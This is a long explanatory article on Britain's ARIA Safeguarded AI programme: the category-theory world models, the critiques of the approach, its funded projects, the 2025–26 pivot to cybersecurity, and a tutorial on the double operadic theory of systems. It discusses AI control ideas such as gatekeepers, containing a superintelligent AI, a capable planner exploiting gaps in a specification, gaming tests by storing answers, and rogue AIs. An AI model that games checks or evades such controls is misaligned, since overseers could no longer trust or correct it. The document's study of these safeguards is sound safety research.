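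| Mixed discrete and continuous parts | A circuit breaker is either open or closed, while voltage varies smoothly. |

Engineers have mathematics for each of these features, but a model that has all of them is usually far too large to solve. Dalrymple and Lynch wanted category theory to give such a model an exact meaning, so that engineers could prove facts about its behavior and compare faster approximations with it. They did not expect category theory to make the model small enough to solve. They contrasted this exactness with current practice, in which the best model of a system may exist only as 100,000 lines of Python with no precise mathematical definition. Such a program's behavior on new inputs is hard to predict.

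They also expected to need several definitions, each suited to its own class of systems, with exact translations between them. An engineer could model a turbine as a smooth system and use theorems that hold only for smooth systems. To connect the turbine to a circuit breaker, the engineer would translate the model into a broader class that allows sudden switches. If the translation is a functor, it preserves how the parts are joined. This is the main reason to think category theory suits the task, although Dalrymple and Lynch said they didn't yet know which categorical structure they would need.

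### Three conjectures

To make the goal more precise, Dalrymple and Lynch used an idea from David Jaz Myers, one of the category theorists at the 2021 summit. Myers had defined "dynamical systems doctrines", each of which specifies what counts as a system, how to compare two systems, and how to compose them. Ordinary differential equations, which describe smooth, deterministic change, already had a doctrine. Dalrymple and Lynch made three conjectures about how far the idea could be extended.

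The first conjecture concerns open systems that change in three ways at once. Electricity demand, for example, drifts upwards in the evening, fluctuates randomly from minute to minute, and drops suddenly when a factory shuts down. The conjecture is that some doctrine covers such systems and lets modellers connect them as they connect ordinary differential equations, with the state of one system setting the parameters of another.

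The second conjecture is about the difference between observing something and bringing it about. If operators start a backup power station whenever a blackout threatens, their records will show that blackouts are more common when the station is running, even though starting it makes a blackout less likely. Judea Pearl's work on causes handles this difference with diagrams of variables. Dalrymple and Lynch conjectured that a doctrine could include Pearl's diagrams as a special case. They thought this plausible because a modeller can force one part of a system's state to a chosen value and let the rest evolve.

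The third, which they called more speculative, is that a single doctrine could do both jobs and let modellers combine the two kinds of model in interesting ways. They described the result as a "big tent".

They estimated that the whole programme could occupy mathematicians, scientists and engineers for decades, although they expected some benefits much sooner. They also wrote that no "conceptual technology and intellectual tradition" other than category theory was mature and broad enough to succeed.

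### Is category theory the only candidate?

Dalrymple and Lynch made that claim in their conclusion and did not compare category theory with any named alternative there. *Compositional World Modelling* (Dalrymple, 2024), a report on a March 2024 meeting that prepared the theoretical part of the British programme, mentioned Modelica and DTDL. Modelica is a language for describing physical systems by their equations, and DTDL is a Microsoft format for describing digital replicas of equipment. Dalrymple judged that neither could adequately express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural networks that control them. This may well be right, but neither language was designed for that purpose, so ruling them out does little to show that category theory is the answer.

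Dalrymple's report also compares the project to the relational model of databases. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed treating data as tables that obey an algebra, and modern databases grew out of this idea. The comparison shows how much a good choice of algebra can achieve, but not, in advance, that category theory is the right one for world models.

Probabilistic programming is a more serious rival to category theory. A probabilistic program makes random choices, such as drawing tomorrow's wind speed from a distribution, and an algorithm can then infer likely causes from data. In a paper that Dalrymple co-led, he and his colleagues present probabilistic programming as a formal language rich enough for world models, and mention that one such language, Scenic, has had some success in modelling the surroundings of self-driving cars. Modellers can use this approach without knowing any category theory.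 But the two are only partly rivals, because researchers have used categorical constructions to give some of these programs an exact meaning. Dalrymple and Lynch cite one such construction for programs that are both probabilistic and differentiable.

Engineers can also connect components through contracts. The battery's maker might guarantee 10 megawatts as long as the grid's frequency stays above 49.5 hertz. If the rest of the grid guarantees that frequency without relying on the battery, the two contracts fit together, and nobody has to examine the inside of the battery again. Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques that divide a system into components and infer such contracts automatically, and they report that this has helped analysis to scale. Engineers can therefore combine proofs about parts into a proof about the whole without explicitly using category theory. But contracts don't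 provide a way to connect a guarantee about voltages to one about market prices when the two use different mathematics, and category theory seems most useful for translating between them.

Category theory also helped with the subtler problem of combining the two kinds of ignorance, chance and free choice. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and an opponent, whose habits nobody knows, calls heads or tails. An opponent who calls before the toss is right half the time, but one who calls after seeing the coin could be right every time. The obvious way to combine chance with free choice therefore gives different answers depending on which comes first, even if the two are supposed to be independent. This breaks the law that separate processes can run in either order with the same result, so modellers could no longer trust their string diagrams. Dalrymple reported that, in the few months before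 the meeting, researchers had identified a combination for which the order doesn't matter.

The evidence supports a more modest claim than the one from 2023. Category theory is a reasonable choice for translating between kinds of model and for finding definitions that compose, but not necessarily the only one. The British programme now describes it more cautiously. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a restatement of the programme's aims, its director Nora Ammann calls categorical and diagrammatic foundations "our bet". For software, the document lists category theory as one of five traditions to build on, along with databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers.

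### Can a model cover enough of the world?

Most critics have focused less on category theory than on the idea of a formal world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

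Dickson thought that the most worrying hazards were too complex to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple one. Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, would require simulating the body for years.

Ammann replied in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point was that a model must be sound to ensure safety, but doesn't have to be exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, researchers could compare each of its proteins with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledged that current technology couldn't fully carry out such a test, but doing so is a far smaller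 task than simulating a body.

The reply deals well with Dickson's demand for precision, but less well with the demand for completeness. The test covers one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned another, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell. A sound model can allow for any value of a quantity it includes, but not for a hazard its authors never thought of. Kolly and Segerie conceded this about credal sets, saying that they help with "known unknowns" but don't solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

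Supporters of the approach have other answers. Dalrymple once made the same criticism of Stuart Russell's work, arguing that "the map is not the territory", but came to think it plausible that people could make good enough maps if they allowed for unknown probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup if reality departs from the model. This is sensible as long as the departure can be detected in time to switch.

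They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate models of the world were possible. This seems to prove too little, because the safety plan needs a model that people understand, and the AI's model might be in a form that no person could read or audit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a more practical objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the three components hadn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time listing threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

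In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds added that advocates stress well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, and the need for guarantees about advanced AI when discussing why the approach matters. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

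The objection about scope is hard to dismiss. Ammann accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. This narrower scope makes success more likely but leaves out much of what people use AI for. She answers that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or rogue AI could do elsewhere. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about the AI itself.

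### Does the specification hide the hard part?

Even with a perfect world model, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Engineers can specify an acceptable range for a power grid's frequency, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that measurable substitutes for such concepts tend to fail when a capable system optimizes for them.

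The usual response is to propose a narrower proof. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, defended an earlier proposal for DNA synthesis machines in a comment on Ammann's reply. He said that no machine would have to determine which sequences are safe. A board of experts would approve a list, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. An engineer could plausibly prove this, and the result would be useful. But the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof wouldn't protect against its mistakes.

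Nate Soares of MIRI had a related worry about the AI that does the planning. Responding to Drexler, he argued that dividing a system into separate services fails in one of two ways. Either the services lack the heart of intelligence and can't do anything important, or one of them is so capable that it presents the whole alignment problem again.

Dalrymple accepted that the planning component would be highly capable. He said the specification and the proof would keep it directed at the right objective, so a harmful plan would fail the check regardless of why the planner produced it. This is a real answer, but it makes safety depend even more on the model and the specification, since a very capable planner is likely to find any gap in them. Dalrymple also accepted that the plan might "route around the central problem" if that problem was building an AI to which humanity could defer forever.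 He saw the plan as a stopgap until there was a better theory. Soares remained sceptical of the technical hopes, but considered the plan "maybe feasible if they do work out".

### Who would write the models, and how fast?

A common objection to formal models is what researchers call the bitter lesson, that AI has advanced mainly by learning from data and that systems built on hand-written knowledge have tended to lose. Ammann argued that this counts against hard-coded rules of thumb but not against formal languages, because AI systems can use learning and search to write formal models too. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubted that people could write an adequate model of something like the world economy entirely by hand. The disagreement is over whether people must be able to read the finished model.

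Dalrymple and colleagues give a good reason to hope that world models can be made readable. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well, so a readable model of a domain may be easier to obtain than a readable account of an AI that has mastered it. They admit that people are harder to model, because any accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a kind of general AI. They suggest treating human choices as unknown and requiring the system to be safe whatever people do. But a checker that cautious might reject nearly every useful plan, as the reader who summarised the 2022 post had feared.

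Category theory could make the models harder to read, because biologists and engineers would have to review them in an unfamiliar language. Kolly and Segerie reported Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the main exposition of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of unknown probabilities. They pointed to existing software that hides the categories from its users as a sign that this problem can be solved.

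The other difficulty is time. In Kolly and Segerie's account, an international consortium would start building the system by 2029, which doesn't fit well with decades of mathematical work. The plan therefore relied on AI to speed up the research. Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but expected it to help much less with models and specifications until it was too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and point out their gaps. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that AI has since progressed faster than the programme anticipated, and that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Dickson was therefore right that specifications would remain difficult, even if AI is now a much better assistant than he expected.

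A small working example would have been the quickest way to settle some of these disputes. A critic who reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post asked how anyone would build a robot factory and prove it safe, and thought that researchers should have tested simple prototypes before funding so much fundamental mathematics. In early 2025 one of the post's two authors agreed that the lack of prototypes was "concerning". Nobody had made the version of Super Mario using infra-Bayesianism that was on the original timetable. A reader who had studied the theory with Kosoy for half a year replied that neither of them could guess what such a game would be.

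## The British programme's money, projects and change of course

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). Researchers were to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents and let them act only within limits agreed for a particular use. One use was balancing Britain's power grid, which ARIA said had cost £7 billion in 2022/23.

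ARIA split the programme into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 would create languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. Certificates are mathematical objects used to verify, with little computation, that a system meets its specification. Technical Area 2 would adapt frontier AI to help experts write the models and to train controllers that a program could verify. Technical Area 3 would test the results in real industries. Most of the category theorists worked in the theory part of Technical Area 1, known as TA1.1.

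ARIA's first call, for theory, offered £3.5 million, about 6% of the budget, and led to 22 projects. If ARIA spent exactly that sum, the average project got about £160,000. In early 2025 it offered £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces, and expected to support three to six teams, according to a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning.

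### The 22 theory projects

The theory teams had to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. ARIA wanted one final document, about as long as a dissertation, and all the work had to be open-source and free of patents.

The table sorts the projects by how much category theory they appear to involve, based mainly on ARIA's descriptions. The last column gives each project's status on ARIA's list in August 2026.

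| Project lead | Subject | Category theory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabio Zanasi | Rules for string diagrams of random processes | Central | Closed |
| David Corfield | Philosophical uses of applied category theory | Central | Active |
| David Jaz Myers | A framework for composing models of systems | Central | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Measuring how far apart two systems' behaviours are | Central | Active |
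| Matteo Capucci | A framework for comparing specification languages | Central | Active |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | Programming directly with categorical constructions | Central | Closed |
| Sam Staton | Categorical probability, including imprecise probabilities | Central | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Petri nets that switch between modes of operation | Central | Active |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Graphical languages for probabilistic specifications | Central | Active |
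| Nicola Gambino | Profunctors, a generalisation of functors | Central | Active |
| Ohad Kammar | A calculus for random processes | Some | Closed |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | A logic of quantities for machine learning | Some | Active |
| Alexandra Silva | A logic for randomised programs that run at the same time | Some | Closed |
| Alex Kavvos | Logics in which a change of state carries evidence | Some | Active |
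| Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | Types that bound the costs of probabilistic programs | Some | Active |
| Alessandro Abate | Certificates for AI agents | None | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | Modelling and verifying random systems | None | Active |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Learning theory for safe AI | None | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Protocols for components that communicate | None | Closed |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Certificates for random systems over time | None | Active |
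| Stefano Gogioso | Fast tensor calculations for checking neural networks | None | Closed |
| Fernando Rosas | Choosing the right level of detail for a world model | None | Active |

By this count, category theory is central to ten projects, five use some of it and seven use none. Some of these classifications are debatable. ARIA's descriptions of the work by Kavvos and by Rajani and Orchard don't mention categories, but logicians often use categories to give meaning to such logics and type systems. Gogioso's tensor networks are closely related to string diagrams, so someone else might place that project a row or two higher.

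One example of a categorical project is Zanasi's, which aimed to find complete sets of rules for string diagrams of random processes. A set of rules is complete if it can turn any diagram into any other that describes the same process. An engineer or a program could then determine whether two models agree by redrawing their diagrams.

Giacobbe's project does not need category theory and is closer to a safety proof. It concerns supermartingales, which assign each state of a system a number that never rises on average as the system runs. If the number is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 100 in every dangerous state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching danger. Checking these conditions can be much easier than simulating everything the system might do.

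Kosoy's project was the only one about the learner rather than the learner's surroundings. Kosoy and colleagues at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience studied agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world, and tried to bound how much such an agent loses through its ignorance. Of the 22 project descriptions, only theirs mentioned AI that might match or surpass human intelligence. The project's inclusion suggests that ARIA wasn't funding category theory for its own sake, at least at the start.

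### Topos Research UK and the problem of integration

Twenty-two teams working on 22 formalisms would not produce a single language. Translating directly between the formalisms would take 231 translations, one for each pair, while translating each into a common framework would take only 22.

Topos Research UK, the Topos Institute's British branch in Oxford, was to supply that framework. Myers led the project with Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind, David Spivak, and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. They proposed to use Myers's theory of systems to help experts and other interested people work together to design an auditable model of an AI system's surroundings. They also committed to preparing the theory for use in the rest of the programme.

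Several other teams also proposed ways to unify formalisms. Kammar's group proposed either to embed other formalisms in its own calculus or to embed its calculus in theirs. Gambino offered profunctors as "a unified semantics for Safeguarded AI", Komendantskaya and Atkey wanted an umbrella framework for verified machine learning, and Calinescu planned a universal framework for random models. These proposals covered different areas, so they weren't all competing for the same role. Still, Myers would have had to integrate formalisms whose designers had their own plans for integration.

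The groups did at least share people. Lynch also belonged to Staton's team in Oxford. Capucci worked with Komendantskaya and Atkey while leading his own project, guided by Myers's theory.

### The pivot of November 2025

The biggest change began with the £18 million machine-learning award. ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for it. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not reject them all. The chief technology officer asked what would happen if they just stopped. Dalrymple hadn't considered that, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

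He gave this account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025. He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he thought AI companies would soon produce many of the skills the award was meant to develop. ARIA therefore had less reason to pay a separate team to develop them.

The forecast looks sound for software. ARIA has since cited a 2025 test in which off-the-shelf language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% of those in Lean, a stricter language for mathematical proofs. But the cancelled award was also meant to help experts model complicated physical systems, and success at writing verified programs is weaker evidence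 that the forecast holds for that work.

Dalrymple also widened the scope of the toolkit that Technical Area 1 was building. It had been meant for controllers of cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical equipment. He now wanted it to cover the verification of software and hardware, groups of AI agents that people could audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once relied on dedicated wires but now use the internet for those connections, where attackers can reach them.

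Dalrymple hoped that frontier AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, which ARIA would release as open source. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program could pass a hundred sorting tests by storing the hundred answers, but nobody could prove that it sorts every list. Dalrymple called the arrangement a win-win because better models would in turn make the tools more valuable. The safety programme would also be helping to make frontier models more capable, which some people in the field would consider a drawback.

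### Teams released and teams closed

That November about 60 people, many of them category theorists, held a week-long meeting about the programme in Edinburgh. Baez had chosen not to take part in the programme. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), posted on the blog Azimuth on 20 November, he reported that all but a few teams "have been cut off from the main project" and could now do as they liked. He thought integrating all their formalisms would have been a huge job for Myers.

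In Baez's account, three pieces of work remained. Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build a "categorical core", software for programming with ideas from category theory. Myers would continue with the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), the general framework for building systems from parts. Others would work on examples, including one by Jade Master on a kind of Petri net. Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole theory by September 2026.

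ARIA's list gives a milder impression, with 15 theory projects active and seven closed in August 2026. Eight of the ten projects centred on category theory were still active, compared with seven of the other twelve, so the closures didn't fall hardest on category theory. With so few projects, some of them hard to classify, the difference could easily be chance.

Both accounts can be right, because a team that no longer has to contribute to a common theory can still have a contract and continue its own research, as Baez's phrase about doing as they liked implies. In 2026 ARIA said that a change of director would not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of anyone in Technical Area 1. Baez based his account on conversations with some of the people involved and apologised in advance for any errors.

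Some researchers stayed in the programme after their projects closed. Master's project is on the closed list, although Baez named Master as the builder of one of the examples. Yoshida's theory project is also closed, but in April 2025 Yoshida and Dave Parker won funding for an applied project to measure the safety of AI systems that run business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). Two members of Yoshida's theory team joined them. Some of the closed contracts may have reached their planned end.

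The number of active projects is a poor guide to how many teams were still working on the common language. Baez's much shorter list probably gives a closer count. ARIA first spread its money across many formalisms, then about a year and a half later based most of the theory on one of them, Myers's framework. This was a reasonable choice given the timetable, but it made the programme more dependent on that framework.

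### A new director and a new thesis

Early in 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part of the programme. It cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical uses, let the first-round projects run to their planned end, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. One first-round project was SAILS, led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

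ARIA said the original applications were meant to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than an open chat service. This made sense as long as developers might keep the riskiest models from the general public, a hypothesis ARIA now considered falsified.

The move to cybersecurity also weakened the link between the programme's demonstrations and its category theory. The case for category theory had relied on systems like power grids, whose models have to combine many kinds of mathematics. A model of a firewall needs far fewer kinds, and engineers can describe much of a firewall's behaviour in the discrete mathematics they already use for software.

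Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA said she had effectively been running the programme alongside him. Kathleen Fisher had meanwhile become ARIA's chief executive. She had earlier led HACMS, an American military research programme that used formal methods to protect vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, against hackers.

In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis for the programme. The aims of the first, from early 2024, were to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme would instead try to improve "societal resilience", mostly by making software and infrastructure harder to attack.

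The £18 million from the cancelled award went to tooling, the new name for Technical Area 1. Applications became Technical Area 2. By May, ARIA had committed all the tooling money. The programme was due to finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann continued to back category theory, and her requirements for the theory are still very broad. It has to handle change that is deterministic, random or open to free choice, and systems whose states are neither discrete nor finite in number. The only limit on the set of possible states is that it must be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of well-behaved pieces can cover it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole number line. The specifications may compare outcomes with what would otherwise have happened. For example, an operator might want proof that an AI controller raises the chance of a blackout by no more than 0.1 percentage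 points compared with doing nothing.

She also set aside part of the programme, TA1.4, for questions that mathematics can't answer, such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. TA1.4 also covers trust between organisations. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system the company actually runs.

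### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

Ammann's thesis covers the failure of the gatekeeper plan in half a sentence. Dalrymple explained it more fully in a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Alignment with Awakening*. He said all his work from 2022 to 2025 had rested on the premise that researchers would develop a safe method for using AI, and that countries would then agree that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous had to use that method or an equivalent one.

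Dalrymple no longer thought an agreement for all sides to slow down was feasible. At the end of 2025, Reuters had reported on a large Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He thought it hardly mattered whether the effort would succeed, because Chinese leaders had enough reason to believe it would, and that was enough to spoil any such deal.

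His second reason seems to carry more weight. He argued that coordination would be easy if everyone believed advanced AI had at least a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but that the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. Some companies and governments, in his view, would now prefer a race even if a universal slowdown could somehow be guaranteed. Dalrymple thought a big warning incident could change this, but considered one unlikely. He also thought the United States and China might reach a narrower agreement to let only vetted organisations use the most capable models.

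In 2022 Dalrymple had estimated that his plan would take five to ten years. Many people thought this was far too optimistic, and one critic, Connor Leahy, had said 30 to 60 years. By 2026 Dalrymple thought that even five to ten years was too long, because the method would already need to be ready.

Dalrymple's view of the technical problem had changed much less. He still believed that people could keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and get useful work out of it, provided they asked only for things with a unique right answer. For example, a grid operator could ask for the cheapest schedule of power stations and add enough tie-breaking rules that exactly one schedule qualifies. The AI could then only hand over that schedule or withhold it. He guessed that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of GDP, which would be a large market but would leave out most of what people want from AI.

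The biggest change was in what Dalrymple wanted the tools for. He now expected many AI systems to be aligned and some to go rogue. He argued that the aligned systems could form a coalition against the rogue ones, but only if they could prove things to each other, which the programme's software would let them do. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 5%.

Safeguarded AI was originally supposed to work even if nobody could trust the AI, but a defensive coalition needs many trustworthy AIs, and proofs about firewalls and power grids can't provide them. Dalrymple's confidence that such AIs will exist comes mostly from long conversations with recent models, and he has acknowledged that he can't pass this evidence on to others.

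Ammann is more careful on this point in her thesis. A small checking program can test a proof no matter which AI wrote it, so the method doesn't require trust in the AI. But she accepts that AI's usefulness to the programme depends on how reliable and aligned it is, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

Engineering work continued throughout. In the interview, Dalrymple said that the long theory document was due in September and that programmers had started on Kolm, a database that checks proofs. World-modelling tools for supply chains, power grids and drug manufacturing were on schedule for the end of 2027, though he acknowledged that none were available to try yet.

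### Money for cybersecurity

ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which build software and prove it secure, and one "red team", which tries to break in. Each blue team would get roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million, so one team could receive as much as ARIA had first offered for all the theory work.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and chooses a harder target. A team that started on 1 September 2026 and continued to the end of November 2027 would have time for about eight cycles. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

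Proving software correct used to take far too much work for this pace. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work. It argues that this would give defenders the advantage, because an attack relies on the program doing something its designers didn't intend, and a proof can rule that out for every possible input.

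The argument is good within its scope, but ARIA acknowledges that it doesn't cover attacks that rely on stealing passwords, deceiving employees or tampering with supplies. It estimates that attacks using none of these methods account for 30% to 40% of the global cost of cyberattacks. ARIA's claim that a solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year is weaker, since it rests partly on extrapolating from an estimate for 2020.

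The red team is a sensible response to critics of the original plan, who had complained that a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. An outsider who breaks into a verified component within a week has found a gap in one or the other. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a demonstration, and the red team's test is one that could plausibly fail in public.

The blue teams' work won't be much of a test of the category theory, however, because they could succeed without using anything from DOTS or fail for unrelated reasons. ARIA's main precedents, HACMS and seL4, relied on established verification methods, and Ammann describes the applications as a way to find out what current techniques can do.

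ARIA later began accepting blue-team proposals on a rolling basis until 31 October 2026 and reviewing them in quarterly batches, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The status of the theory projects on ARIA's *Funded projects* page did not change between August and September. By then ARIA had moved Safeguarded AI from the funding area "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In October the Topos Institute advertised a two-year postdoctoral post in Oxford that would run past the end of the programme.

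## The double operadic theory of systems, step by step

DOTS, the framework ARIA came to rely on, covers both how systems fit together and how they compare with one another. The main account is *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), which ARIA funded. Libkind and Myers remark that "no one can quite agree on what a 'system' is". An electrical circuit, a set of differential equations and an epidemiologist's diagram are all systems under some definition. Libkind and Myers list the questions that anyone who uses the word has to answer and study what all good answers have in common, without trying to settle on one definition.

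Myers had published on the subject since at least 2021, and ARIA listed the project under an earlier name, double categorical systems theory. Baez said in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that his work on open systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, also helped inspire DOTS.

### Interfaces, interactions, systems and maps

An interface is the part of a system that its surroundings can see or affect. When a thermostat controls a room's heater, the room's interface has one input, the heater's setting, and one output, the temperature. The thermostat's interface has the temperature as input and the heater's setting as output.

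An interaction is a way of joining interfaces. Here one wire carries the temperature to the thermostat and another carries the setting back to the heater. An interaction has inner interfaces, which belong to the parts, and an outer one, which belongs to the whole. The outer interface might be a wall display that shows only the temperature. An engineer can draw all this before choosing a thermostat, because the drawing refers only to interfaces.

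Each system has an interface. When an engineer applies an interaction to some systems, the result is a new system with the outer interface. The heated room is therefore a system too, so the engineer can wire it into a model of a house, and the house into a model of a street.

A map between two systems can show that one is a simplified version of the other, or that one sits inside the other. It can also pick out a particular behaviour, such as a temperature that rises and falls in a regular cycle. Each map between systems comes with a map between their interfaces, which translates the inputs and outputs of one system into those of the other.

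### Why there are two directions of arrow

Earlier theories handled some of these ingredients well and others badly. One tradition treats interactions as an operad (hence "operadic"), a collection of operations that each take several inputs, give one output, and can be plugged into one another. Operads suit wiring, which turns several systems into one, but the basic version has no maps between systems. Baez and three colleagues added maps in 2017, but only between systems with identical interfaces. This rules out many useful comparisons, such as that between a clock and a heated room, which have different interfaces. Comparing the two is a good way to study the room's behaviour.

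The other tradition treats a system as a morphism from an input to an output and joins systems end to end. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis extended this approach to include maps between systems with different interfaces. But Libkind and Myers point out that the modeller then has to design each interface with a particular connection in mind. If one place in a Petri net has to connect to two places in another, the modeller must list that place twice on the interface. In DOTS the modeller lists it once, and the interaction makes both connections.

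DOTS needs separate kinds of arrow for wiring and comparison. "The room is wired into the house" is an example of wiring, and "the clock's ticks match the room's temperatures" is an example of comparison. Following one with the other doesn't give a relationship of either kind. A double category keeps the two kinds separate. It has objects, loose and tight arrows between them, and squares, each with two loose and two tight sides.

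The philosopher David Corfield, who has a project in the same programme, gives a simpler example in his slides, *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (2025). The objects are sets, the loose arrows are relations, and the tight arrows are functions. Suppose R relates people to the shops where they work, and S relates towns that have a direct bus between them. One function sends each person to their home town, and another sends each shop to its town. A square exists if the two functions respect the two relations, meaning that whenever a person works in a shop, a direct bus links the person's home town to the shop's town.

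In DOTS, interfaces are the objects, interactions are loose arrows and maps of interfaces are tight arrows. A system is a loose arrow that starts from a dummy object, written •, and ends at the system's interface. A map of systems is then a square:

```
•  ── system ──▶  interface  ── interaction ──▶  interface
│                     │                              │
│     system map      │       interaction map        │
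▼                     ▼                              ▼
•  ── system ──▶  interface  ── interaction ──▶  interface
```

The horizontal direction represents composition, since a system followed by an interaction is another system, and the vertical direction represents comparison. Most of the framework's value comes from the rule that the two squares join along their shared side to form a larger square, so a comparison of parts and a matching comparison of their wiring yield a comparison of wholes.

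One further operation puts systems side by side without letting them interact. Engineers use it to collect the parts before wiring them together.

### A room and its thermostat

A Moore machine is a simple model of anything that changes in steps. It has a set of states S, a set of inputs I and a set of outputs O, together with two functions:

- a readout r : S → O, which gives the output in each state
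- an update rule u : I × S → S, which gives the next state from the current input and state

Suppose that a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. Its states are whole-number temperatures T, and its readout shows the temperature:

r(T) = T, u(on, T) = T + 1, u(off, T) = T − 1

The thermostat has two states, on and off, and its readout shows its state h. It switches on below 19 degrees and off above 20, and otherwise stays as it is:

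u(T, h) = on if T < 19, off if T > 20, and h if T is 19 or 20

Side by side, the two form one machine whose state is a pair (T, h). A lens supplies the two inputs this machine needs from outside, a setting for the heater and a reading for the thermostat. A lens that turns a machine with inputs I and outputs O into one with inputs I′ and outputs O′ consists of two functions. The first, O → O′, computes the new machine's outputs from the original machine's outputs. The second, I′ × O → I, computes the original machine's inputs from the new machine's inputs and the original machine's current outputs.

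For the heated room, the only outside input is the tick of time, and the two functions are:

- outward: (T, h) ↦ T, so the display shows the temperature
- inward: (tick, T, h) ↦ (h, T), so the heater receives the thermostat's setting and the thermostat receives the temperature

The inward function swaps the two outputs. This loop doesn't make the definition circular. A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, so both outputs are known before either machine updates.

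Both machines now update at once. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the composite goes through these states:

| Tick | Temperature | Heater | What the thermostat does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | on | stays on |
| 1 | 20 | on | stays on |
| 2 | 21 | on | switches off, since 21 is above 20 |
| 3 | 22 | off | stays off |
| 4 | 21 | off | stays off |
| 5 | 20 | off | stays off |
| 6 | 19 | off | stays off |
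| 7 | 18 | off | switches on, since 18 is below 19 |
| 8 | 17 | on | stays on |
| 9 | 18 | on | stays on |

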